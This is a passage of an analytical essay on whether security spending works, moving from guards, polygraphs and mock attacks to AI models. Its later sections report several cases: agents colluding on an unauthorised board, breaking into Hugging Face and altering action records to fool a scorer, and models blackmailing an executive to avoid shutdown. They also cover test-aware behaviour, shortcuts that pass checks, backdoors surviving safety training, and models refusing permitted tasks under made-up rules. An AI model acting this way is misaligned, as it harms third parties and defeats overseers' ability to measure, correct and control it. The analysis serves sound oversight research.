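In Sagan's version, adding a third guard slightly reduces protection, and six guards provide none. If each added guard instead makes every guard 15% less effective, protection peaks at five guards and falls to about 85% at ten. If the reduction is 5%, protection stays above 99% from five guards to more than thirty and falls to about 96% at fifty. Bunn thought a proportional reduction more plausible, since many sites employ large numbers of guards and their managers evidently don't believe the guards have stopped working. Those managers could all be making the same mistake, though, and Bunn acknowledged that there were no published data on the size of the effect.

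Bunn also described effects that Sagan had left out, some of which make adding guards less useful and others more useful. Hurried hiring can mean weaker background checks, less training and tired guards on longer shifts, and interviews with guards suggested that this was happening at some American plants after 2001. But some guards at power plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight if their force were large enough to win. If each guard becomes more effective as the force grows, a small increase may add little security while a larger one adds a lot.

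Sagan's last worry was overcompensation, in which managers who feel safer take more risks, such as running more dangerous facilities. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested all three effects in a computer simulation where managers hire guards until security reaches the level they want. When managers hired more guards than they could supervise, more infiltrators got in, and security rose for a while and then fell. Overcompensation alone didn't reduce security, but it left the system with so little margin that infiltrators could do more damage.

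In the simulation, shirking alone only made security more expensive, but this result depends on managers who keep hiring even when protection falls. In the conference version, Ghaffarzadegan assumes that guards work at 70% of their normal effectiveness when a site has 1.2 times the usual number, and at 55% when it has twice the number or more. These figures imply that a site that hires 20% more guards ends up with 16% less protection, while one that doubles its force ends up with 10% more. A manager whose budget ran out after the first 20% would therefore have paid to make the site less safe. The remedy that worked in the simulation was to expand supervision along with the guard force, but the cost of supervision is easy to leave out of a budget for new guards.

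### Two people for one job

Bunn accepted that hiring more guards raises the chance of hiring a traitor, but he pointed out that it also makes a traitor easier to stop. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the other four are in serious trouble. With twenty guards, one traitor should make little difference. A larger force also has enough people for the two-person rule, a form of separation of duties in which nobody does a critical task alone. American nuclear weapons handlers routinely follow this rule.

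Suppose the example above adds a two-person rule, so that a theft by guards needs two disloyal guards at the same site. Suppose also that disloyal guards find each other whenever two are at the same site. With six guards, the expected number of thefts falls from 756 to about 158, nearly all of them by outsiders. The best number of guards rises to twelve or thirteen, with only about 9 thefts expected (arithmetic). The rule makes the larger force worth having without anyone having to identify the disloyal guards.

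But disloyal guards may not need luck to find an accomplice. If one in ten of them manages to recruit or threaten a colleague, the best number of guards drops to nine and the expected thefts rise to about 110, still far below 756. The improvement depends mostly on how hard it is to corrupt a second person, so an organisation that pays for the rule should also spend something on keeping the two guards in each pair independent of each other, for example by rotating partners.

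Threats can defeat a two-person rule by coercing both people at once. In 2004, the vault at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland needed two managers to open it. Thieves took both managers' families hostage, made the men cooperate and left with £26 million. This was a common-mode failure, since both managers were open to the same threat. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

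Honest staff can also weaken the rule. Norman warns that the most dedicated workers will get round any safeguard that stops them doing their jobs, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. Bunn and Sagan describe a security door at a Russian nuclear site that American auditors photographed standing wide open on the day they visited.

The two-person rule is also expensive. Staffing a post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, so a second person adds just over four full-time jobs, before holidays and sickness. Few organisations could afford that for every task, and Bunn recommends it where a single insider could cause a catastrophe. Russia's nuclear weapons guards work under a three-person rule, which means a traitor must win over two colleagues instead of one, but adds another four jobs to each post.

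## How do security programmes learn whether their spending works?

If a nuclear site puts a second person on every vault shift and finds no thefts the following year, its managers can't tell whether the second person prevented one. Perhaps nobody tried, or somebody took material without the staff noticing. An engineer who replaces a worn bearing gets clearer feedback, because a broken bearing usually stops the machine.

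How much a manager can learn from a year without detected incidents depends on how likely the defences are to detect them. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that an employee is stealing from it. If its checks had a 90% chance of catching a thief within the year, finding no one lowers that estimate to about 1%. If they had only a 30% chance, the estimate falls to about 7%, and if the thief has learned to avoid the checks altogether, it stays at 10%. The company's records look the same in all three cases. To interpret them, the company needs to know its detection rate, which it can't work out from the records because they don't include the thieves it missed.

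### Staging the attack

An organisation can measure its detection rate by paying for attacks on itself. Red teams carry out such attacks, as do penetration testers, specialists whom the organisation authorises to break into its computers and report how they did it. Because the organisation knows about these attacks, it can count the ones its defences missed.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages mock attacks every three years at each commercial nuclear plant and at two fuel factories that handle weapons-usable material. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, describes two phases. In the first, inspectors walk round the site, learn how many guards it has and where they stand, and play out attacks on a model of it. They then write scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with help from members of the US Special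 Operations Command. In the second, a mock attacking force modelled on the design basis threat tries to reach the plant's safety equipment and pretends to destroy it. One group of guards fights the attackers while another goes on protecting the plant. Electronic equipment simulates the weapons and explosives.

The attackers try to disable a complete "target set", the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. The NRC then gives the exercise one of four grades.

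| Grade | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the site's approved plan effectively | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers disabled part of a target set but not all of it | 1 |
| Ineffective | The guards did not carry out the approved plan effectively | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something unusual skewed the result too much to judge it | 0 |

Since 2018, between zero and two exercises a year have been ineffective, for a total of eight. Each of the eight led to a "green" finding, the lowest of four levels, which means very low security significance. Someone who saw only the levels of the 2025 findings would not have known that any exercise had gone badly.

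A grade of "effective" shows that the guards beat the specified attackers, on routes the inspectors had thought of, on a day when the plant knew the inspectors were coming. The plant needs advance notice because it provides a second group of guards. A similar worry applies to AI models that might recognise a test. A simulated gunfight also cannot show whether guards would stay for a real one.

Two exercises every three years are also a small sample. A site that loses one mock attack in five would still pass both exercises 64% of the time, and a site that loses half would pass both 25% of the time. The inspectors target suspected weaknesses, so they learn more from a pass than they would if they picked scenarios at random. But their exercises don't test weaknesses they overlook.

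Scores also depend on how the test is run. In 2014 the NRC found only one failure to protect a target set in 23 exercises. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* compared this with reports that American airport screeners failed 95% of tests with mock explosives or banned weapons. The magazine found the comparison reassuring but noted that the testing methods differed. The nuclear guards may well be better at their job, but we can't tell from these two figures how much better.

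After the 2026–2028 round, the NRC plans to watch each plant run a single exercise of its own, as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden of inspection. A plant may learn more from looking for its own faults than from an inspection. But it also has a reason to choose an attack it can beat, and a plant that would lose one in five exercises has an 80% chance of passing a single one.

The exercises are most informative when the guards fail to stop the attack. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares security to science and mathematics, where people keep a claim until somebody finds a counterexample, then replace it with a better claim. A failed exercise is a counterexample to the claim that the guards could stop that attack, and the plant can fix whatever went wrong. A run of passes shows only that these testers haven't found a counterexample. Managers would therefore do better to judge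 testing by the weaknesses it leads them to fix than by the pass rate.

### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

Testing employees for disloyalty is harder than testing guards, because spies are so rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, who take a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This means the test would rate a random spy as more suspicious than a random loyal employee nine times out of ten. According to the report, that is better than anyone should expect from a real polygraph.

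A polygraph measures heart rate and other bodily responses, and the examiner decides how strong those responses must be for someone to fail. The committee calculated results for a sensitive threshold and a strict one. The last two rows show percentages calculated from its counts.

| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
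| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that somebody who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that somebody who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.08% |

To catch most of the spies, the agency has to accuse about 200 loyal people for each spy it catches, and it can avoid that only by letting most of the spies through. This is because fear of failing the test affects the body much as lying does. Some loyal employees therefore respond more strongly than some spies, and any threshold the examiner sets will misclassify some people. Loyal employees outnumber spies by 999 to 1, so the 16% of them who fail the sensitive test far outnumber the spies it catches. For half of those who fail to be spies, the test would have to fail only 8 loyal employees, fewer than one in a thousand.

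Passing the strict test hardly clears anyone, because it lowers an employee's chance of being a spy only from 0.1% to 0.08%. The test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but a test that passed everybody would classify 99.9% correctly.

Doctors have the same problem when they screen for rare diseases, and they usually follow a positive result with a better test. The committee pointed out that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph, and advised agencies that use it at all to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate. Repeating the polygraph would cut the 1,606 people who failed to about 262, including six spies, if the second result were independent of the first (own calculation). The actual reduction would be smaller if, as is likely, people whom the first test made nervous were nervous again.

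These figures also don't account for spies preparing for the test. The committee based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies of people with no training in beating it, and warned that serious spies have the motive and the resources to learn how.

The committee thought polygraph tests could deter spies or prompt confessions, benefits that don't appear in the table. Both depend on people believing the test works, and officials who believe it may relax other precautions. The Energy Department, whose laboratories the committee had in mind, later cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people means fewer false accusations, but an accusation becomes more likely to be right only if spies are more common among those still tested. If all ten spies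 were among 2,500 employees, eight of them and about 400 loyal staff would fail the sensitive test, so about one failure in 50 would be a spy, instead of one in 200.

### Claims that no result can refute

An agency can also respond to poor detection by adding precautions. The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that defenders can always find evidence for adding a precaution but never for dropping one. A break-in proves that a system was insecure, but no observation proves a system secure, because an attack may still come. Refuting the claim that a precaution is necessary would require identifying a system that is secure without it, which nobody can do. Mistaken precautions therefore stay in place, and their costs add up.

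His main example is passwords. He had used the same six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't refute the advice to use a longer one, since a thief might guess his tomorrow. Following all such advice can be impossible. Remembering a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would take as much memorising as the first 1,362 digits of pi. Without evidence, people also can't tell which advice matters most, and a survey of 231 security experts found that they ranked it very differently.

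Herley states the main replies himself. Lifeboats make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. Attackers may ignore a weakness only because they have found an easier one. And if an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers might have to follow millions of people for several years to show that a precaution helps. A precaution with no visible effect may therefore still be worthwhile. But the same replies could be used to defend a useless precaution, so Herley's point still holds.

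His remedy is for defenders to state the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference. Mock attacks can create such conditions. If a plant with thirty guards defeats the attackers, the exercise supports the claim that thirty are enough, but it does not test whether the plant needs thirty. The plant could test that by staging the same attack against twenty guards. The NRC's exercises exist to find significant deficiencies, so they can reveal too little protection but not too much.

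### Why most possible attacks never come

Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) examines why so few careless people are harmed online. One survey found that 90% of users shared passwords across accounts, yet estimates put the share of users who lose control of an account each year below 5%. If security were only as strong as its weakest link, careless users would lose their accounts far more often.

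Their answer is that an attack on many people has to be profitable on average. Some people use their dog's name as a password, so learning the name will occasionally get a thief into a bank account. But suppose each name costs him $1 of effort to learn, and one in a thousand opens an account worth $200 to him. A million names would cost him $1 million and bring in $200,000. He can't target only the thousand profitable victims because he doesn't know who they are. The careless users are safe because there are too few of them to be worth finding.

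That protection depends on what the thief's effort costs. If software cut the cost of a name to 10 cents, the same million names would cost $100,000, and he would make a profit. As with the price of deterrence, cheaper attempts can make an adequate defence inadequate, and the defender could not have predicted this from past losses.

The argument also assumes attackers who want only money and don't know their victims. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, another of Herley's papers, concludes that attacks on chosen individuals need value that is visible and concentrated in a few hands. An intelligence agency's files and a nuclear plant fit that description, and their attackers may not care about profit. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, accepts that defending against every possible attack is "appropriate in high-assurance settings". His case against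 overspending is therefore strong for ordinary internet users but weak for the few targets someone has a particular reason to attack.

### How many attacks would justify the money?

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart asked how many attacks the increase in American domestic security spending since the attacks of 11 September 2001 would have to prevent to be worth the money. They put the increase at $75 billion a year, including $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion for state and local governments (Mueller and Stewart, *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*). In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they found that it would have to prevent 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, each like the 2010 Times Square car bomb had that bomb gone off. That is one attack prevented for every $45 million spent.

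Assuming larger attacks makes the spending look better, but not enough to justify it. The 2005 bombings on London's trains and a bus killed 52 people, and the analysis, as Nieman Watchdog published it, put the loss from such an attack at no more than $5 billion. The extra spending would break even only if more than 30 such attacks were coming each year. If one were coming each year, each dollar would buy 3 cents of benefit. Budgets also leave out costs that fall on other people. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* includes among these the delays to passengers wrongly matched to the no-fly list, and 2,300 lives lost by the end of 2003 because fear of flying and the inconvenience of extra screening presumably led people to drive instead.

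Mueller and Stewart's threshold already includes attacks that were deterred and so never seen, and it is hard to believe that the spending deterred four car bombs a day. The possibility of very large attacks is a better objection to their calculation. A benefit of 3 cents per dollar on $75 billion is about $2.25 billion, so the calculation seems to assume that the extra measures prevent a little under half of the $5 billion loss. On the same assumption, the spending would break even if a $1 trillion attack would otherwise happen once every six years, or a $5 trillion attack once every thirty (arithmetic).

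Officials can't tell from experience whether the second of those rates is right. If such an attack came once in thirty years on average, there would still be a 37% chance of a thirty-year period without one. But this uncertainty doesn't entitle them to assume the worst. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, accuse officials of "probability neglect", meaning that they plan for worst cases without asking how likely these are. An agency that justifies its budget by the risk of a trillion-dollar attack should at least be able to show that it spends the money on preventing that attack, since much of what stops a car bomb would do little against a stolen nuclear weapon.

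### Stopping at the certified minimum

Many firms can't measure how much harm their security spending prevents, so customers and regulators often ask for a certificate instead. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry is introducing star ratings for companies' cybersecurity, partly because attackers reach large firms through weakly protected suppliers. Three stars require a self-assessment that a security expert confirms, four require an outside certifier, and five are for areas such as defence. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) extends Gordon and Loeb's model to predict how firms will respond to the ratings.

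In the paper's main example, a firm has an expected loss of 250,000 before it spends anything. Each star level costs a minimum amount, deters some attackers and brings in more business as the ratings spread. The table uses the paper's numbers, except for the unrated firm's spending and the remaining losses, which are calculated from its formulas.

| Rating | Spending | Expected loss that remains | Adoption of the ratings at which the firm moves up to this level |
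|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,700 | 13,100 | – |
| Three stars | 60,000 | 2,300 | 11% |
| Four stars | 75,000 | 600 | 66% |
| Five stars | 105,000 | 40 | 98% |

At every star level, the firm spends exactly the minimum. Five stars cost 42% of the expected loss, above Gordon and Loeb's 37% ceiling, so the firm buys them mainly to win customers. But the result that no firm exceeds the minimum follows largely from the assumption that the lowest standard costs more than firms would otherwise choose to spend. If three stars cost less than about 37,300, a three-star firm in this example would spend more than the standard required.

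Making the first step cheaper can discourage firms from taking the next. When Kanai and Matsuura lower the cost of three stars to 50,000, the firm never moves to four, however widely the ratings spread. A fourth star would then cost another 25,000 and gain the firm at most 24,400, made up of 20,000 in new business and 4,400 in lower expected losses (arithmetic). They call this the "checkbox compliance trap". The firm is right to stop at three stars on its own accounts, but a breach at a supplier also harms its customers, and the supplier doesn't pay for most of that harm. Kanai and Matsuura add that a real subsidy would probably work better than their simulation suggests, because it would lower the firm's bill without lowering the standard of protection.

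The ratings may also make it harder to learn what works. If all the three-star firms spend the same amount, their breach records can't show what more spending would have achieved. Kanai and Matsuura have no data yet, but they want to compare how often firms at each level suffer incidents once the system is running. They suspect that skilled attackers might use five-star ratings to find valuable information, so the best-protected firms could have some of the worst records.

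## Is an AI model that adapts to oversight an adversary in the security sense?

The supplier who hid defects in welds and the spy who avoided jobs that needed a lie-detector test could learn about the defences, could choose how to respond, and wanted something the defender was trying to prevent. An organisation needs to budget for an adversary only when all three conditions hold.

If either of the first two conditions is missing, failure rates remain a good guide. The third matters because people whose aims don't conflict with the defender's will usually stop getting round a defence once their reason for doing so goes away. A worker who props open a locked door with a waste basket has studied a defence and got round it, but he would probably stop if the company gave him a quicker way through, whereas a spy would look for another way in.

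Aims can also conflict to different degrees. A salesman who pads his expenses wants some of his employer's money but doesn't want to ruin the company, so he pads whichever claims are easiest to pad, not those that would do the most damage. Allocating a budget to guard against the worst possible attack would be a poor way to stop him.

### Noticing tests and responding to them

Recent AI models often recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. According to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, in some misalignment evaluations Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under test. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4, did so less than 10% of the time.

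OpenAI says each new generation of its models is better at detecting when it is being evaluated, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Stronger models more easily notice made-up data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, or obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A test that was realistic enough for one generation may therefore fail with the next, even if the developer built it from real conversations.

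These figures probably miss some cases, since researchers mostly count the times a model says it suspects a test. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic accepts that its measures are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

Models also behave differently when they recognise a test. CNAS reports that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to evaluation awareness. This is better evidence than a correlation because the tests stayed the same, although the suppression may have had other effects.

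Suspecting an evaluation doesn't always make a model look better. In a study published on 3 November 2026 and described by Infobae, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with similar real cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, and wrongly did so in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

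What mattered most was what the model took the test to be measuring:

| What the model inferred | Attempts that respected the warning |
|---|---|
| The test measures respect for warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| The test measures resistance to planted malicious instructions (wrong) | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

A model that mistakes a warning for a planted instruction has a good reason to ignore it. A deceptive model would try to look safer in tests than in real use, but these models looked less safe in tests. Hsu and Arnesen caution that their tests matched real cases only approximately and that they studied only six models. Still, their result suggests that models can meet the first two conditions without meeting the third.

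### Adapting without noticing

A model can also learn to pass its checks without recognising them. CNAS describes a robot arm trained with human feedback to grasp objects. The people giving feedback watched through a camera, and the arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to have grasped it. The arm had no concept of an observer. Training reinforced whatever behaviour people approved, much as a pesticide leaves behind the insects that happen to resist it.

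To illustrate this selection, suppose a model attempts tasks honestly 99% of the time and takes a shortcut the other 1%. Honest attempts pass an automatic check half the time, and shortcuts always pass. If each round of training makes a method more common in proportion to how often it passes, the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts doubles every round. Shortcuts make up 56% of attempts after seven rounds and 91% after ten.

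Suppose the developer adds a second check that catches 99 of every 100 kinds of shortcut, all equally common at first. If the developer trains the model on both checks, the one kind that passes both makes up one attempt in 10,000 at first. It still takes over, but after fourteen rounds instead of seven. If the developer keeps the second check out of training and only reads its results, that check still flags 99% of the shortcuts at round seven. Real training is much less tidy, but the same thing happens whenever a developer rewards a model for passing a check that has gaps.

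Keeping a check out of training protects less against a model that reasons about checks, because the model may work out or guess that the check exists and change its behaviour without being trained against the check.

The two kinds of adaptation can also strengthen each other. Since late 2024 developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. CNAS reports that more reinforcement learning seems to dramatically increase models' awareness of evaluation. A habit of reasoning about the grader could spread through training because, like the shortcut, it earns higher scores.

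### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began to communicate, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began,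 more than 90% joined quickly. In their reasoning, they recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but judged that it would help the group.

The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could get a passing score on impossible tasks. Stealing the answers seems to have mattered less. The agents had inferred from a published paper about the benchmark that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject dishonest solutions. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so much of their effort went into defeating a defence that didn't exist. An opponent can therefore meet the first condition, learning about defences, and still be mistaken about what they are.

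At least 20% of the transcripts showed a clear interest in altering that record, or about 50% under looser criteria. About 7% contained altered entries. All the alterations the investigators found were small tests, though they may have missed better-hidden ones. In every case they saw, the stated purpose was to fool the scorer, not a human.

The agents also showed little interest in changing the record of their reasoning, though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but one explanation they suggest is that OpenAI tries not to train models on their reasoning. That would fit the example of the second check, since training gives a model no reason to disguise anything that isn't graded.

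The agents' aims conflicted with OpenAI's, because the agents wanted to pass and OpenAI wanted an accurate measurement. The conflict was narrow, and without the impossible tasks much of the motive might have disappeared, as it would for the worker with the waste basket but not for the spy. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do.

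The investigation had limits that matter for this question. The team used AI agents to read most of the transcripts, though it said they were often unreliable, and it couldn't query the main model involved. Its scope didn't include whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances. It inferred their motives largely from their written reasoning, and a model might leave out anything it wanted to hide from people. But these agents wrote so openly about cheating that the team's interpretation is more believable than it would be for a model whose reasoning looked innocent.

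### Overeager, hostile or just cautious?

Other developers had similar incidents in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, together with motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) later reported further cases, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website, but described their effects as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe.

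OpenAI explains its models' ordinary misbehaviour in much the same way. When it had GPT-5.6 Sol respond to real coding tasks from its own employees, the model did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to in about 0.25% of them, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. OpenAI attributed this to eagerness to finish the task and too loose a reading of instructions.

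Such behaviour can make a measurement unreliable whatever the motive. METR estimated that the length of task the model could complete half the time was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

The companies have an interest in these explanations, because customers would rather buy an overeager model than a hostile one. But people can also see hostility that isn't there. In November 2026 users complained that Claude was sabotaging their work. Anthropic spokesman Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained it to, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). He suggested that the model was sometimes so strict about rules it had made up that it refused permitted tasks. In Anthropic's own tests, a new model, Mythos 5.2, stopped work on open-ended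 research tasks without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions.

The users had some reason for suspicion. Arbus admitted that for two days in June Anthropic had secretly restricted some requests about building advanced AI models. The restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic. A user with an unfinished task could not have told from the result whether the cause was sabotage, excessive caution or a hidden restriction by the developer.

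### What a rating of "low" covers

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic rates the expected harm from misalignment it knows about as "low" and considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about.

Four narrower claims support that second judgement, and none is stronger than "unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the processes Anthropic actually used, and its tests of the finished models. Together they can justify more confidence than any one alone, but how much more depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. If each alone would cut the odds of severe misalignment fourfold, four independent lines of evidence would cut them 256-fold, but four that depended on the same flawed tests would cut them only fourfold. The actual reduction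 is probably somewhere in between. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness as a limitation, and unnoticed awareness would weaken the tests of the finished models and perhaps some of the experience with earlier ones.

METR reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from the report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Reviewers working on those terms can test the company's reasoning but not the evidence behind it.

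Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November. The blogger thezvi tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. However, he called the company's comparisons between successive models "a function of vibes" and rejected its conclusion that the model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. Around the start of December, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to KTVU.

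A low rating means Anthropic expects little harm from a model, partly because of the safeguards in place, so the model could still be an adversary. Similarly, a bank may expect to lose little to dishonest cashiers because it has cameras over the tills, and it would be unwise to remove the cameras because of that estimate.

### The case for treating models as insiders

A June 2026 memorandum from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, urged Washington to extend its insider programmes to AI models. Pistillo and colleagues argue that models now have both the access and the capacity for harm that make a person an insider.

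Models already run on the US military's classified networks, and its AI platform, GenAI.mil, has had over 1.3 million users. As evidence of harmful actions, the memorandum cites experiments in which models leaked information, sabotaged tasks or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. In one experiment, which CNAS also describes, models with access to a simulated company's email discovered that an executive was having an affair, and leading models regularly blackmailed the executive to avoid being shut down. Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and the memorandum says that models that misbehave in controlled experiments won't necessarily do so in deployment.

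Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from the one human insiders pose. They add that it may be greater for now, because most insider rules refer to "a person" and so may not cover models.

The argument better supports the claim that models can be insiders than the claim that they are adversaries. A model that only makes mistakes can be an insider, just as a careless clerk can. But an agency gives a careless clerk better training and investigates a spy, and it would waste money on both if it confused them. Limiting access and monitoring activity make sense in either case, so the memorandum's recommendation to extend such measures to models holds whether or not the models are adversaries.

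### How a model differs from a human insider

An agency can't design its employees, whereas a developer makes its model and can run it as often as it likes. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 400, a thousand trials have a 92% chance of revealing this at least once. A human employee might take years to do a thousand comparable tasks. Repetition helps much less if the model recognises the trials as tests.

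Developers can also deliberately train a model to be misaligned and see whether their tests catch it, which would be unthinkable with a person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish models in public use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, such as one nicknamed "Hacker-Opus". A deliberately misaligned model may not resemble one that becomes misaligned by itself, but these tests still give developers some idea of their detection rate, which an agency that screens for spies almost never has.

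Developers can also read a model's reasoning and the record of its actions, but there is far too much for people to read it all. Pistillo and colleagues report in the same November study that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. The automated systems that review the rest may share blind spots with the models they monitor.

Those shared blind spots come from another difference, which is that copies of a model share its flaws. Suppose that each of 10,000 employees independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of being disloyal, while 10,000 copies of one model behave alike, with the same chance that all of them are disloyal and otherwise none.

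| | 10,000 separate employees | 10,000 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number who are disloyal | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that at least one is disloyal | over 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Chance that both members of a pair are disloyal | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The expected number of traitors is the same, but the organisation with employees will almost certainly have a few, while the one with copies will almost certainly have none, with a small chance of having 10,000. A two-person rule makes the first organisation a thousand times safer but doesn't help the second.

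In practice, copies of a model don't always behave alike, because each responds to its own instructions and surroundings. The agents in the Hugging Face attack came mostly from one internal OpenAI model, and more than 90% of the long-standing members of the board, but not all, joined in. One that refused reasoned that the activity was malicious. Even so, far more agents colluded than many nuclear sites plan for, since those sites prepare for a single insider.

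The shared flaws also have an advantage. A developer who finds one can retrain the model and replace every copy, whereas an employer can dismiss a disloyal worker but can't change his loyalties. However, retraining may not remove the flaw. Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until they encountered a particular trigger, and the hidden behaviour survived later safety training, according to CNAS. Because the researchers deliberately created the behaviour, the experiment shows that such a flaw can persist, but not how often one arises.

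Developers may also lose some of this advantage as models take over the work of building models. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged as of November 2026. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned model in that position could both pass its misalignment on to its successors and sabotage the tests meant to catch it, which few human insiders are in a position to do.

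### Whether a model has a lasting aim

A spy like Hanssen can keep a secret aim for years and wait for a better moment. A model usually starts each run with no memory of the last one, so it can't carry a plan forward unless the plan comes from its training or from something it can read.

The Hugging Face agents relied largely on a shared message board. It kept their results, so new agents picked up where others had left off and projects lasted for days. When many of the runs ended around 12 July, including those of every central coordinator the investigators had identified, the attack died down. Cutting off the message board might therefore have done more to stop the attack than cutting off any one agent. With a spy, cutting off shared records would rarely do more than cutting off the person.

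The tendency behind the attack lasted longer than the plan. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. A model with no lasting aim may still behave similarly whenever a similar task comes up. A record of past failures is useful again against that sort of threat, provided the developer doesn't change the tasks or the training much. But the same record would be misleading if the model had a stable hidden aim carried over from training.

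### The argument over the security mindset

The machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope has objected to using computer security as a guide to alignment research. He argues that the training process doesn't think or search for flaws in the developer's plan, and that the mathematics that determines how far a model games its instructions isn't working against anyone. He agrees that a developer who had already produced a misaligned model would face an adversary, but he thinks the main task is to avoid producing such a model.

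He also thinks researchers have made enormous progress on that task, mostly by starting from large models trained on vast amounts of text. His example is the language model RoBERTa. With little of this preliminary training, it picked up superficial shortcuts from a limited set of examples. More of this training led it to prefer the general rules of language that people would have wanted it to learn, and no opponent responded by inventing a new shortcut.

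His critics accept that training is neutral but reply that the resulting model may not be. Training searches for a model that scores well, and whether that model is hostile depends on the data and scoring rule that people chose. If most choices lead to a model with the wrong aims, developers need to look before training for ways their plans could fail, because afterwards the model may be able to work against them. The critics also ask whether methods that work because a model isn't thinking about them will keep working once it starts to.

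The two sides therefore agree that a misaligned model would be an adversary and that the training process isn't one. They disagree about how often training produces such a model, and reasoning about the analogy can't settle that. For budgeting, the dispute is over the probability of facing an attacker, not how an attacker behaves.

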